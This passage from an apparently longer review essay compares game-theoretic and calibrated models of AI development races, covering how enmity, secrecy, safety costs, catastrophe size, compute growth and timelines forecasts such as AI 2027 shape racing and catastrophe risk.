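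The upper limit comes from the case of a firm slightly ahead of a rival that never slows down. By slowing to the speed of the threshold, the leader can avoid danger until the rival catches up. The rival's progress is the same either way, so the leader gives up the full (1 − *g*)α. If the danger is larger than that, slowing down is the better choice even against a rival that races.

In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. For every unit of profit a firm now earns per unit of time, pacing together forever is worth 0.4 to it and racing forever is worth about 0.345, so both firms prefer pacing. But a firm that expects the other to race regardless gets 0.345 by racing and 0.340 by slowing down until the other catches up, so it races too.

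The same numbers therefore allow two very different predictions. Firms that start level at the threshold and pace face no danger, while firms that race will eventually have a disaster. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the firms' expectations of each other decide which one occurs. A modeller who stops after finding one would report it as the result and miss the other.

If safety progresses faster, both limits fall. With *g* = 0.9 they are 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm gives up little by keeping to a threshold that moves almost as fast as the firm can. However, the firms can't increase *g*, because the model doesn't let them invest in safety research. Gan's three companies do have that choice, because they divide their computing power between capability and safety.

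The firms' starting capabilities also matter. Capabilities above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause, so a pause helps only after the threshold has caught up. If the firms start too far above it, they lose more by waiting than they gain, and they keep racing even under the pacing strategy.

Cooperation isn't always safe either. For some values in the region where both equilibria exist, Fudenberg and Koh find that both firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. A simulation that measures only how much the competitors cooperate could therefore miss the risk from this kind of cooperation.

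### What competitors know about each other

Fudenberg and Koh also study firms that can hide their progress. Each firm deploys a new AI model after a fixed lag. Until then, the rival can't see the model, and it doesn't affect profits or danger. A firm that has promised to pace can therefore race in secret during the lag and build a lead. Its rival will race once it finds out, but by then the lead is permanent.

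The longest lag that pacing can survive depends on the danger. If the effective hazard is below the lower limit, pacing fails however short the lag. If it is at or above the upper limit, pacing can survive any lag. In between, as long as the danger never rises above the upper limit, their equations give a longest lag that pacing can survive. With the same α, β and *g* as before, a discount rate of 3 (also from their example) and a constant danger of 0.9 above the threshold, this lag is about 0.61 units of time, a little more than half the average time before a disaster if both firms race. With a danger of 0.6, it is only 0.09. A simulation that leaves out secrecy could therefore be right about firms that fear a disaster enough but wrong about firms that fear it somewhat less.

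Information makes the race safer here but more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, mainly because their teams move only once. A team that learns it has a close rival can use this knowledge only to work out how much safety it must give up. Firms that move repeatedly can also punish a rival they see speeding up, and the fear of punishment holds the rival back.

The two papers also vary different information. Armstrong and colleagues vary what the teams know about each other's ability before the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms know where both of them start, and the lag before they see each other's progress varies. So their result doesn't include the harm done when two competitors discover that they are nearly level. It supports letting outside evaluators track a company's internal progress, which they suggest would shorten the lag, but it doesn't show that a company's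 first disclosure of its position is safe.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager keep the question about ability but change how a competitor wins. In their model, a lead in performance raises the chance of victory without guaranteeing it, and they vary how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead raises that chance. Competitors who learn about each other can then relax if they find that they are far apart, but they race harder if they find that they are close.

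Armstrong and colleagues' model also has both effects. With two teams, μ = 0.6 and *e* = 1, the leader is safer with public information than with none if its lead is more than 0.3, which happens a quarter of the time. On average the close races outweigh these cases, partly because even the smallest lead is certain to win, so a tiny cut in safety can decide the race. If luck also plays a part, a tiny cut only slightly improves a team's chance of winning, and learning that a rival is close does less harm. These two models therefore differ in their assumption about how surely a small lead wins, and both differ from Fudenberg and Koh's in whether competitors can respond to what they see.

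### The safety cost and the size of the lead

The safety cost is the speed or money a developer gives up by developing more safely. Armstrong and colleagues fix it at 1, the amount complete safety takes off a team's score. If complete safety takes off *k* instead, the same derivation gives a safety of μ/(*nek*) when nobody knows any capabilities. Halving the safety cost therefore has the same effect as doubling μ. With two teams, μ = 0.6 and *e* = 1, halving it from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 70 to 40 percent. With five teams, the risk falls only from 88 to 76 percent.

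When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is Δ/(*ek*), where Δ is its lead, *e* is enmity, and *k* is the capability lead that full precautions would use up. At maximum enmity (*e* = 1), the leader can take a share Δ/*k* of full precautions without falling behind.

Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe study a race that unfolds over time in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). States compete to use a risky technology, and a state that waits can learn more about it first. In such a race, a state gives up time for safety, and its lead is how long it can wait before a rival overtakes it.

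For example, suppose proper testing takes six months. A state that is eight months ahead can finish the tests and still be first, but a state that is four months ahead has to choose between being safe and being first. If better methods cut the tests to three months, the second state can do both, as the first already could. A model that includes the delay from testing but treats all competitors as level would not show this difference, because no competitor in it has a lead to use for testing.

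A bigger lead can make the competitor who is behind more reckless. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, the follower never wins in equilibrium, so its recklessness doesn't affect the risk. If luck can put the follower ahead, its recklessness adds to the risk.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states competing to build superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly everything of economic value. Each state either races, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system completely safe, which slows it down. For some assumed levels of harm from a catastrophe, the leader pauses and the state behind it takes the opportunity to race, an outcome the paper calls "Subversion".

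Putting numbers into their equations shows how much the state behind can gain by racing. Suppose its rival's lead is 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 a state gives up for safety in their model, and luck plays a fairly small part (their σ = 0.1). If both states pause, the one behind wins 12 percent of the time. If it races while the leader pauses, it wins 38 percent of the time, and the overall chance of catastrophe is 5.7 percent, well below the 15 percent if both raced. With this larger lead, the danger comes mostly from the state that is behind, so a policy that only makes the leader more careful would not address it.

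### Whether a worse catastrophe slows the race

It seems natural that competitors would slow down if they thought the catastrophe would be bad enough. Three recent models disagree about this.

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) call their model "mathematically neutral". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. In the model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. Exactly one will develop AGI first, and a country that accelerates alone is more likely to do so. The first country gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

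Take *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and a 75 percent chance of being first for a country that accelerates alone. Each country can then expect:

| Own choice | If the rival keeps to the baseline | If the rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6 | 4 − *c* |
| Accelerated | 8 − *c* | 6 − *c* |

If *c* is less than 2, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, yet both would do better if both stayed at the baseline. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. If *c* is more than 2, a country is better off at the baseline as long as its rival stays there too. Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are then both equilibria, and the countries must trust each other enough to reach the better one.

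But if the rival accelerates, the cost *c* lowers a country's payoff equally whether or not it accelerates too, so *c* cannot affect its choice. With *c* = 100, the country expects −94 if it accelerates and −96 if it doesn't, and accelerating is still better however large *c* is.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a model around the fact that a shared loss cancels out when a country compares leading with following. Two countries are already racing and have to decide when to deploy an AGI worth *V*. It is safe with probability π and otherwise causes a catastrophe in which each country loses *D*. The country that deploys pays an investment cost *I*. In the winner-takes-all case, the leader expects π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* and the follower expects −(1 − π)*D*. Both payoffs include the same expected loss, so leading is better whenever π*V* is more than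 *I*, whatever the size of *D*.

If π = 0.8, *V* = 30, *I* = 10 and *D* = 100, the leader expects to lose 6 and the follower expects to lose 20, so a country deploys even though it expects a loss. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". A larger *D* widens the region, because deploying becomes worse but remains better than coming second.

The follower's payoff assumes that if one country holds back, the other deploys at once with the same chance of catastrophe. If neither deployed, both would get 0, which is better than losing 6. Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons shows how much this assumption matters. If holding back preserves the peace, waiting is worth 0. With the same numbers, *V* then has to reach 37.5 before a first strike is worthwhile, and a larger *D* raises that threshold.

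He also assumes that safety improves with research time, but he compares the two countries' payoffs at a single moment, with the same π for both. If a country that holds back instead gains time for more safety work, so that π is 0.9 when its rival deploys, the follower expects −0.1*D* and the leader expects 14 − 0.2*D*. Waiting is then better whenever *D* is more than 140. A fairly small improvement in safety therefore makes the decision depend on the size of the catastrophe again.

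A larger *D* can also make a country hurry more, if it thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's and so expects deploying first to lower the risk. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". In general, a competitor's decision depends on the cost of the catastrophe multiplied by how much it thinks that decision changes the probability. If it believes its decision makes no difference to the probability, no cost, however large, will slow it down.

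In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state's decision always changes the probability. The winner's choice alone determines the danger, so a state that pauses and still wins has prevented a catastrophe even if its rival was racing. A safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. With two level states, the same small part for luck and *W* = 1, their formulas give these results:

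| Cost of a catastrophe, compared with a safe win | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Less than about 1.6 times | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 times | Both race or both pause |
| More than about 8.9 times | Both pause |

Above 8.9, a state pauses even if its rival races, which cannot happen in Abraham and colleagues' model. These limits depend heavily on how the equations treat luck. If σ rises from 0.1 to 0.2, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one of the two states always builds it. σ actually controls how reliably a lead brings victory, so it is the same factor as decisiveness in Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model.

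This also means that if both states pause, one of them still wins, with no risk, so the moratorium isn't quite a world without superintelligence. A state that doubted a pause could make the technology completely safe would have less reason to agree to one.

Raising *C* is equivalent to lowering enmity, although Roussel and colleagues present the possibility of a catastrophe worse than losing the race as an advance on Armstrong and colleagues. Adding *C* to every payoff and dividing by 1 + *C* leaves the competitors' choices unchanged. A safe win is then worth 1, a catastrophe 0, and a rival's safe win 1 − *W*/(1 + *C*), so the enmity *e* is *W*/(1 + *C*). If *W* = 1 and a catastrophe is nine times as bad as a win is good, *e* = 0.1, the low-enmity case in the first table. The new outcomes probably come less from *C* than from the choice between only two options and the element of luck.

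| Model | What happens if one side holds back and the other doesn't | What a worse catastrophe does |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Both still face the full added danger | Makes mutual restraint stable, but never restraint by one side |
| Tan | The other side deploys at once, with the same danger | Nothing, unless the two sides differ in safety |
| Roussel and colleagues | The danger disappears if the careful side wins | Makes restraint worthwhile, eventually even for one side alone |

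Repeated choices can also change these conclusions. In another version of Abraham and colleagues' model, the two countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. A country that breaks an agreement gets a head start of one round before its rival accelerates too. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and a country earns the same at either pace until then, the numbers used above imply that an agreement holds when *c* is more than 0.2, rather than more than 2 as in the one-move game. The head start is worth only a tenth as much because AGI has only a 10 percent chance of arriving during it. This result requires the rival to notice the breach within a round, which is the same condition on secrecy that Fudenberg and Koh found.

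### What the proofs leave open

If two games differ in one assumption and give different results, that assumption can matter, but whether it matters in the real race depends on where that race falls in the range of possible values. Nobody knows whether the enmity between the American and Chinese governments is closer to 1 or to 0.1, or how much faster a company could go if it dropped all its precautions. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, polls and new government institutes as signs that states increasingly fear losing control of AI. These show that concern has grown, but none of them compares the harm from a catastrophe with the value of winning, so they can't show whether any government is above or below 1.6.

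Agreement between the models would also be weak evidence because, as critics of robustness analysis argue, the models may share a mistake. All seven treat each team, company or state as a single player that calculates its best move. None includes a government that can stop its own companies, or a laboratory whose staff refuse to go along.

Whether a detail can be left out of one of these games without changing the predicted risk depends on the game's other assumptions. When nobody knew any capabilities and μ was 0.6, the risk was the same with two teams as with five at any enmity up to 0.12. But with public capabilities and an enmity of 0.1, five teams had twice the risk of two. Researchers could roughly estimate enmity by asking officials how they rank a safe win, a rival's safe win and a catastrophe, but even an estimate below 0.12 would not be enough to determine whether the number of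 competitors matters.

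## Calibrated models of speed and catastrophe risk

Most of the games in the previous section have no units, so nobody can use them to estimate how many months a rule would add to a race. A calibrated model can produce that estimate, but it needs many more inputs, most of which nobody has measured. Gan's model of three companies is worth examining because its appendix varies most of the inputs and readers can check several results by hand.

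### From computing power to catastrophe

In Gan's model, each company's computing power *K* doubles every six months, whatever the company does with it. Racing companies put 50 percent of it into capability research and 5 percent into safety research, and use the rest to serve customers. Capability *F* runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end, and rises at the rate

d*F*/d*t* = *θ* × 10^*F* × √(*xK*),

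where *x* is the share of computing power in capability research and *θ* is a constant. The square root means that a company needs four times the computing power to go twice as fast. Solving the equation for the length of the takeoff in months, *T*, gives

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/*x*).

When the companies race, *x* is 50 percent and the takeoff time *T* is 18 months. Halving *x* lengthens the takeoff only to 22 months, because a slower company does more of its research later, when it has more chips. Under a common rule chosen to maximise the companies' joint profits, *x* falls to 0.06 percent and the takeoff lasts 69 months. This cut of more than 99 percent makes the takeoff less than four times as long because computing power grows almost 2,900-fold in the meantime. If computing power stayed constant and the race still took 18 months, the same cut would lengthen the takeoff to about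 43 years. Estimating how much time a slowdown would add therefore requires a good forecast of chip supply.

Safety knowledge *S* grows by 0.086 a month if a company keeps 5 percent of its computing power on safety research. The danger at any moment is

*λ* = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × exp(−*S*).

The first term, the state hazard, comes from having a system in use. The second, the step hazard, comes from moving up to a stronger one, so it disappears during a pause. Gan assumes each contributes half the danger at full speed. Adding up *λ* over the takeoff gives the cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*). A 75 percent probability corresponds to *H* = 1.39.

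In this model, safety knowledge divides the danger by about 4.7 after 18 months and by about 380 after 69 months, with no limit on the reduction. This is the main reason the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent in the race to 6 percent under the common rule.

Gan puts three quarters of the full-speed danger in the second half of the capability range, which racing companies cross in the last 3 months. By the same equations, the common rule lengthens the first half from 15 months to about 64, but the second half only from 3 months to a little under 5. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* criticises rules that fix a share of computing power, because most of the extra time comes at low capability, when it is worth least. The extra time still helps in Gan's model because it assumes that lessons from weak systems work just as well on strong ones. If safety researchers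 can learn some of what they need only from the strongest systems, the 6 percent figure is too optimistic.

### The contest and the shared danger

Each surviving company in the model keeps a stake of the same value, and one of them also wins a prize worth three times that stake. A company that takes a month longer loses 0.25 percent of its expected payoff because money is worth less later, and another 2.5 percent because a rival becomes more likely to win the prize. In exchange, the delay makes all three companies safer. The company counts only its own third of that benefit, so the whole benefit has to be worth three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent, before it will accept the delay. (A benefit of 1 percent means that *H* falls by 0.01.)

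Under a common rule, no company falls behind, and the companies together take the whole benefit into account. They keep adding months until another month is worth only 0.25 percent.

Gan also removes the two causes of the race separately. He removes the contest by making the prize a lottery. To remove the shared danger, he has each company count all the harm its own research adds, roughly as it would under a perfect liability law. The table gives the results for both of his assumptions about the danger at full speed. The two figures marked "about" follow from percentages he reports.

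| What makes the companies hurry, besides discounting | Research share (75% case) | Catastrophe risk (75% case) | Research share (25% case) | Catastrophe risk (25% case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and shared danger | 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 33% | 3.1% | about 8% |
| Shared danger only | 0.33% | 12% | 5.2% | about 10% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 6% | 0.72% | 4% |

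In the 75 percent case, removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the contest after the shared danger lowers the risk from 33 to 6 percent, or 39 percent of the gap. In the 25 percent case, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap if it is removed first and 20 percent if it is removed second. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A company that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to every private reason to hurry, including the prize.

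A policymaker choosing between ending the contest and making companies bear the full danger would therefore need to know how dangerous the takeoff is. Ending the contest leaves much less risk in the 75 percent case but slightly more in the 25 percent case, while the common rule is best in both.

### The racing speed is an input

Gan sets the strength of the contest so that companies in this model race at 50 percent of full speed. At that speed in the 75 percent case, a month's delay is worth 8.3 percent. Discounting and the shared danger explain why companies would turn down a benefit of up to 0.75 percent, and Gan attributes the remaining 7.5 percent to the contest. In the 25 percent case, a month's delay is worth 1.7 percent, which leaves about 1 percent for the contest. At a full-speed danger of about 11.8 percent, nothing is left for the contest to explain. The fit fails below that level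 because companies would go faster than 50 percent even without a contest.

The strength of the contest is therefore inferred from whatever speed the model's other motives don't explain, so the estimate would include the effect of any motive the model leaves out. Suppose the true danger is 75 percent but the companies believe it is 11.8 percent. They would move at exactly the assumed speed even without a contest, but a modeller who assumed they knew the true danger would conclude that the contest was fierce. Rules that weaken competition would do little to slow such companies, but convincing evidence of danger could slow them a lot.

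The 18 months and the 75 percent are also inputs, so the model compares the assumed race with alternatives rather than predicting how fast companies will race or how dangerous the race will be. If Gan halves the strength of the contest and lets the companies choose again, they put 8 percent into research, take 29 months and face a risk of 49 percent. If he instead doubles it, they put in 95 percent, take 15 months and face a risk of 81 percent. The result under the common rule is the same each time, because no company can gain on another.

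The inputs are mostly judgements. Four come from a worked example in AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals for regulating American companies: a takeoff of 1.5 years, three companies, a 75 percent chance of AI takeover at full speed, and a chance of about 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. AI Futures Project offers these numbers "for the sake of example" and stresses its uncertainty about the speed of takeoff.

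Gan uses the 40 percent to set how quickly safety research reduces risk, assuming that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would lower the risk to that level. AI Futures Project's estimate covers more than a pause. Its assessors would also push companies towards safer designs, closer monitoring and withdrawing a model caught misbehaving, and the United States would have to stay ahead of China throughout. If those other measures account for some of the reduction, a pause alone would lower the risk less than Gan assumes. His fit is sensitive to this, because if the risk after a pause is above about 49 percent, no strength of contest makes 50 percent a stable research share.

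### Which inputs move the results

The table shows how Gan's results change when he varies one input. In the rows marked with an asterisk, he adjusts the contest so that the companies still put 50 percent into research, and the racing risk is an assumption.

| Change to the model | Racing risk | Common-rule risk | Share of the gap closed by removing the contest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None* | 75% | 5.8% | 91% |
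| Full-speed danger of 25%* | 25% | 3.8% | 69% |
| State hazard a quarter of the danger* | 75% | 4.6% | 91% |
| State hazard three quarters of the danger* | 75% | 7.0% | 91% |
| Takeoff of 9 months at 50% research | 77% | 9.8% | 91% |
| Takeoff of 36 months at 50% research | 66% | 3.8% | 91% |
| Safety research a quarter less productive | 89% | 7.4% | 91% |
| Safety research twice as productive | 44% | 3.5% | 91% |
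| Prize a quarter of the industry's value | 49% | 5.8% | 86% |
| Prize three quarters of the industry's value | 81% | 5.8% | 92% |

Racing is much riskier than the common rule in every row, and the risk under the common rule stays below 10 percent. Rough values for all these inputs, not just the level of danger, are therefore enough to tell whether a common rule would make this race safer. But every row assumes that safety knowledge accumulates steadily without limit, so companies can always wait until the danger is small. Without any such learning, slowing down would only expose the world to each system for longer, and the common rule would not slow the companies at all.

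The fit also fails if the full-speed takeoff takes less than about 13 months. A shorter takeoff spreads the same danger over fewer months, so each extra month with a given system is more dangerous. In a 9-month takeoff, a month's delay at 50 percent research avoids danger worth 11.0 percent through better safety knowledge but adds 6.4 percent through longer exposure. In the 18-month takeoff, the figures are 10.8 and 2.6 percent. In the shorter takeoff, a company whose rivals choose 50 percent would do better by choosing almost zero or going as fast as possible. If Gan instead leaves the contest at its original strength, the companies race at the maximum of 95 percent.

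This range of takeoff lengths is plausible. Gan notes that the AI Futures Project's current forecasts for this period have medians from 9 to 18 months. Part of that range is below the 13-month limit, even though his 18-month figure comes from an example by the same organisation. The forecasts' 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

A similar failure occurs when the state hazard, the danger from having capable systems in use, makes up more than about 79 percent of the total danger. A slower company is exposed to this hazard for longer. The results hardly change as the hazard's share rises from a quarter to three quarters, so testing only that range would miss the failure.

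Gan varies most inputs one at a time, which can hide how such limits change when two inputs change together. His formulas give a minimum full-speed danger of 11.8 percent for an 18-month takeoff and about 9.5 percent for a 36-month takeoff. Someone who expects a slow takeoff and a 10 percent danger could therefore use the model, even though the one-at-a-time test rules out that danger.

### How companies respond to a policy

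Gan's model also allows a comparison of weaker policies, all with a 75 percent danger at full speed:

| Policy | Catastrophe risk |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| One company adopts the common-rule research share alone | 57% |
| Every company spends 25% of its computing power on safety research | 54% |
| Common rule that may delay the takeoff by at most 12 months | 47% |
| Common rule without a time limit | 6% |

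When one company nearly stops its research, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. When every company has to spend more on safety, they all raise their capability research to 75 percent by taking computing power from customers. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on controls and audits, will not slow the race.

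A simulation with fixed speeds would overstate the benefit of safety policies because it would ignore that companies speed up in response. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and no company changed speed, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. In the model the companies speed up, and the risk falls only to 66 percent.

Leaving out foreign competitors probably distorts the comparison more. A rule that adds more than four years to the American takeoff could let a Chinese company catch up, which can't happen in a model with only three domestic companies. The same omission affects Gan's result about openness. If every company published its capability findings at once, nobody could get ahead, and the companies would slow to the common-rule pace. He doesn't account for foreign rivals reading the findings too.

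### Adding companies

Gan's model has two versions, one that fixes the industry's total danger and one that fixes the danger from each company. They differ in how a new company affects the pressure to race. The table, derived from his formulas, shows how much a month's delay must be worth before a company accepts it, with the contest at its fitted strength.

| Companies | Total danger fixed | Danger per company fixed |
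|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 7.5% |

In the first version, when another company joins the race, each company worries about a smaller share of the danger and has one more rival to take the prize from. In the second, each company still counts the same amount of its own danger after a newcomer joins. It also gains less from a month's head start in a crowded field, because its chance of winning is small anyway. This is why the pressure to race peaks at three companies.

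Which version is more realistic depends on how a catastrophe would happen. A fourth company might add little danger if all the companies used similar methods with a common flaw, but it would add a good deal if each company could lose control of its systems independently. A designer who changes the number of players makes an assumption about this, whether or not they intend to.

In both versions, every newcomer also brings its own chips. If six companies instead shared the computing power of three, each would have half as much, and a takeoff at 50 percent research would take 22 months instead of 18. Leaving out the limit on chip supply therefore overstates the speed of a more crowded race.

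### The shape of the curve

Gan's takeoff starts when AI automates machine learning engineering, and other models estimate when that will happen. The timelines model behind *AI 2027*, which AI Futures Project published in April 2025, forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that can do all the coding a company's best engineer does, but faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extrapolated from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and an AI's 80 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes 80 percent of the time.

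The model gave 45 percent weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon is 10 percent easier than the one before. If the first doubling takes *t*₁ months and each later one takes *d* times as long as the last, *n* doublings take

*t*₁(1 − *d*ⁿ)/(1 − *d*) months.

The total time for the doublings never exceeds *t*₁/(1 − *d*). With the model's median of 4.5 months for the first doubling and *d* = 0.9, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, even without any help from AI in research.

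Starting from 15 minutes, an ordinary exponential curve that doubles every 4.5 months reaches 95 minutes after a year, and the accelerating curve reaches 115. The difference would be hard to detect in noisy measurements. After 45 months, however, the exponential curve has reached 256 hours, or about six working weeks, while the accelerating curve has reached infinity.

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous physicist, published a critique arguing that the assumed shape of the curve influenced the forecast more than the data did. Many curves fitted the past measurements well but led to very different futures. If the starting horizon were 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the accelerating curve would still reach infinity on the same date. titotal thought nobody should base life decisions on a model without a strong theoretical justification or a successful test against existing data.

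AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published later that year, accepted that many curves fit the data but defended faster-than-exponential growth. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon. If companies can build such an AI with finite computing power, the time horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

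The argument is sound if its premises hold, but it doesn't show when the acceleration begins. AI Futures Project concedes that growth could stay close to exponential until near the end, although it thinks this unlikely. Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, estimated *d* from his own experience of coding. He got about 0.93 by comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks, and about 0.7 by comparing weeks with years. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 64 months with the first value and after 15 months with the second. Lifland doesn't treat the estimates as strong evidence.

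The response to the point about nanoseconds is that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how hard a doubling is depends on how capable the AI already is. That is reasonable, but the date still depends on *d*, which the data barely constrain.

The critique also exposed a programming error in how the model calculated the speed-up that AI gives to research. Correcting it moved the median date by nine months. The corrections and improvements prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few smaller ones, moved the median in this version from August 2027 to November 2029. They also lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 to 30 percent. AI Futures Project argues that flawed models are still better than intuition alone, since people have to make plans that depend on the timing either way.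 That seems right, but a designer who borrows one of these dates should also run the simulation with other dates.

AI Futures Project has kept revising its forecasts. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the organisation, moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid 2028. The next update, later in 2026, shortened the organisation's timelines slightly further.

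### Fewer parameters, or a whole economy

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces them to eight. METR's note finds that *d* alone could move the date of automated coding in the larger model from 2028 to 2049, and considers the time horizon too poorly defined to settle its value. The simpler model therefore leaves out time horizons altogether. If *S* now stands for the efficiency of AI software, it grows at the rate

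d*S*/d*t* = [*L*/(1 − *f*)]^*α* × *C*^*ζ* × *S*^(1 − *β*),

where *L* is human labour, *C* is computing power and *f* is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. When *f* is 90 percent, people concentrate on the remaining tenth and get through it ten times as fast. As *C* and *S* grow, *f* rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100 percent without reaching it.

The median simulation reaches 99 percent automation in 2032. That date depends most on *β*, which sets how much harder software becomes to improve as it gets better, and on the rate at which more capable systems take over more tasks. The relative importance of labour and computing power hardly affects the date, because both grow quickly. A modeller estimating only this date can probably simplify how the two are weighted.

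METR concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are "fairly robust to simplifications". This is useful evidence because the smaller model drops the disputed accelerating curve and still predicts very fast progress. But the smaller model is a reworking of the larger one and takes many of its parameter ranges from educated guesses in other timelines models, so the two are not independent. It also barely covers the takeoff after AI surpasses human researchers, which is the later part of the period in which Gan's companies race.

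METR's model, like Gan's, takes the growth of computing power as given. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) tries to explain that growth by linking a model of AI development to a model of the whole economy. In the resulting feedback loop, investment pays for more computing power, which produces more capable AI and automates more work, and the extra output can pay for further investment. The main result Epoch AI announced was that large investments in AI, followed by economic growth, would make sense in such an economy. Users can change the parameters in an online version. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model, called some of its cost assumptions controversial but thought that writing them down as equations gave economists "a starting point to argue about".

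An investment loop like GATE's could change Gan's comparison. Under his common rule, the takeoff lasts 69 months only if chip owners keep doubling their computing power every six months while companies do almost no capability research and sell nearly everything to customers. Investors who expected little new capability for years might buy fewer chips. The takeoff would then last longer, and a company that secretly broke the rule would have less computing power to race with. GATE's main components do not include competing developers or a risk of catastrophe, so testing this would require a model that combines its investment loop with a race like Gan's.

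## One race game with simulated populations and with people

The companies in Gan's model work out which speed benefits them most. In evolutionary models, developers instead copy whoever is doing well. Researchers have studied one such race game in simulated populations, on networks and with human players. They changed only some of the rules each time, so comparing the versions reveals what several of the rules do. The versions are not independent tests of each other, because the computer scientist The Anh Han worked on all of them.

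### The rules

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a race of *W* development rounds between two developers. A safe developer completes one step per round and pays a safety cost *c*. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves *s* times as fast, so it finishes in *W*/*s* rounds. The two share market revenue *b* each round in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize *B*, or they split it if they finish together. A developer that is always unsafe has a probability *r* of a setback in which it loses everything it has earned, and one that is unsafe half of the time has a probability *r*/2. An unsafe developer may also be found out, and then it loses that round's revenue.

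In their main example, *c* = 1, *b* = 4, *s* = 1.5 and *B* = 10,000. With 100 rounds, a setback risk of 60 percent and no chance of being found out, a developer's average payoff per round is:

| Own strategy | Safe rival | Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Always unsafe | 61 | 31 |

Two safe developers each get half the prize, or 50 a round, plus 2 in revenue minus the safety cost of 1, for a total of 51. An unsafe developer with a safe rival takes the whole prize in 67 rounds, which is 150 a round, plus 2.4 in revenue. It keeps these earnings only 40 percent of the time, so it averages 61 a round. A developer earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does, but two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones.

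### Copying instead of calculating

Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers in which everyone is equally likely to race everyone else. From time to time a developer compares its average payoff, *f*₁, with another developer's, *f*₂, and switches to the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−*β*(*f*₂ − *f*₁)]),

where *β* sets how much differences in payoff matter. Very occasionally, a developer tries a strategy at random. The model's prediction is the share of time that the population spends with each strategy.

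If half the population is safe and half unsafe, the payoffs above give safe developers an average of about 26 and unsafe ones about 46. With *β* = 0.1, a safe developer that compares itself with an unsafe one switches 88 percent of the time, while an unsafe developer that compares itself with a safe one switches 12 percent. In a large population, the strategy that earns more at an even split is also more likely to take over.

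At a risk of 70 percent, being unsafe against a safe rival pays 46 instead of 61, which is less than the 51 from being safe. Two developers that calculate could then both choose to be safe, or both choose to be unsafe if each expects the other to be. Calculation doesn't determine which outcome they reach, but copying favours being unsafe, because unsafe developers still earn more in an evenly split population, 34 compared with 26. This changes at a risk of about 78 percent, as the table below shows.

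This prediction depends on the assumption that developers can see how earlier races ended and copy the winners. That may be true of companies that compete in many product markets, but it fits a race to superhuman AI poorly, because such a race would probably happen only once.

### Short races and long races

The length of the race determines how the prize compares with ordinary revenue. Over 100 rounds the prize is worth 100 a round, far more than the market revenue of 4. Over a million rounds it is worth 0.01 a round, so developers care mostly about revenue.

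Han and colleagues also include a conditionally safe developer, which starts safe and then copies its rival's previous move. The table gives the approximate limits from their formulas, again assuming no chance of being found out.

| | Short race | Long race |
|---|---|---|
| Risk above which developers earn more if all are safe than if all are unsafe | 33% | 50% |
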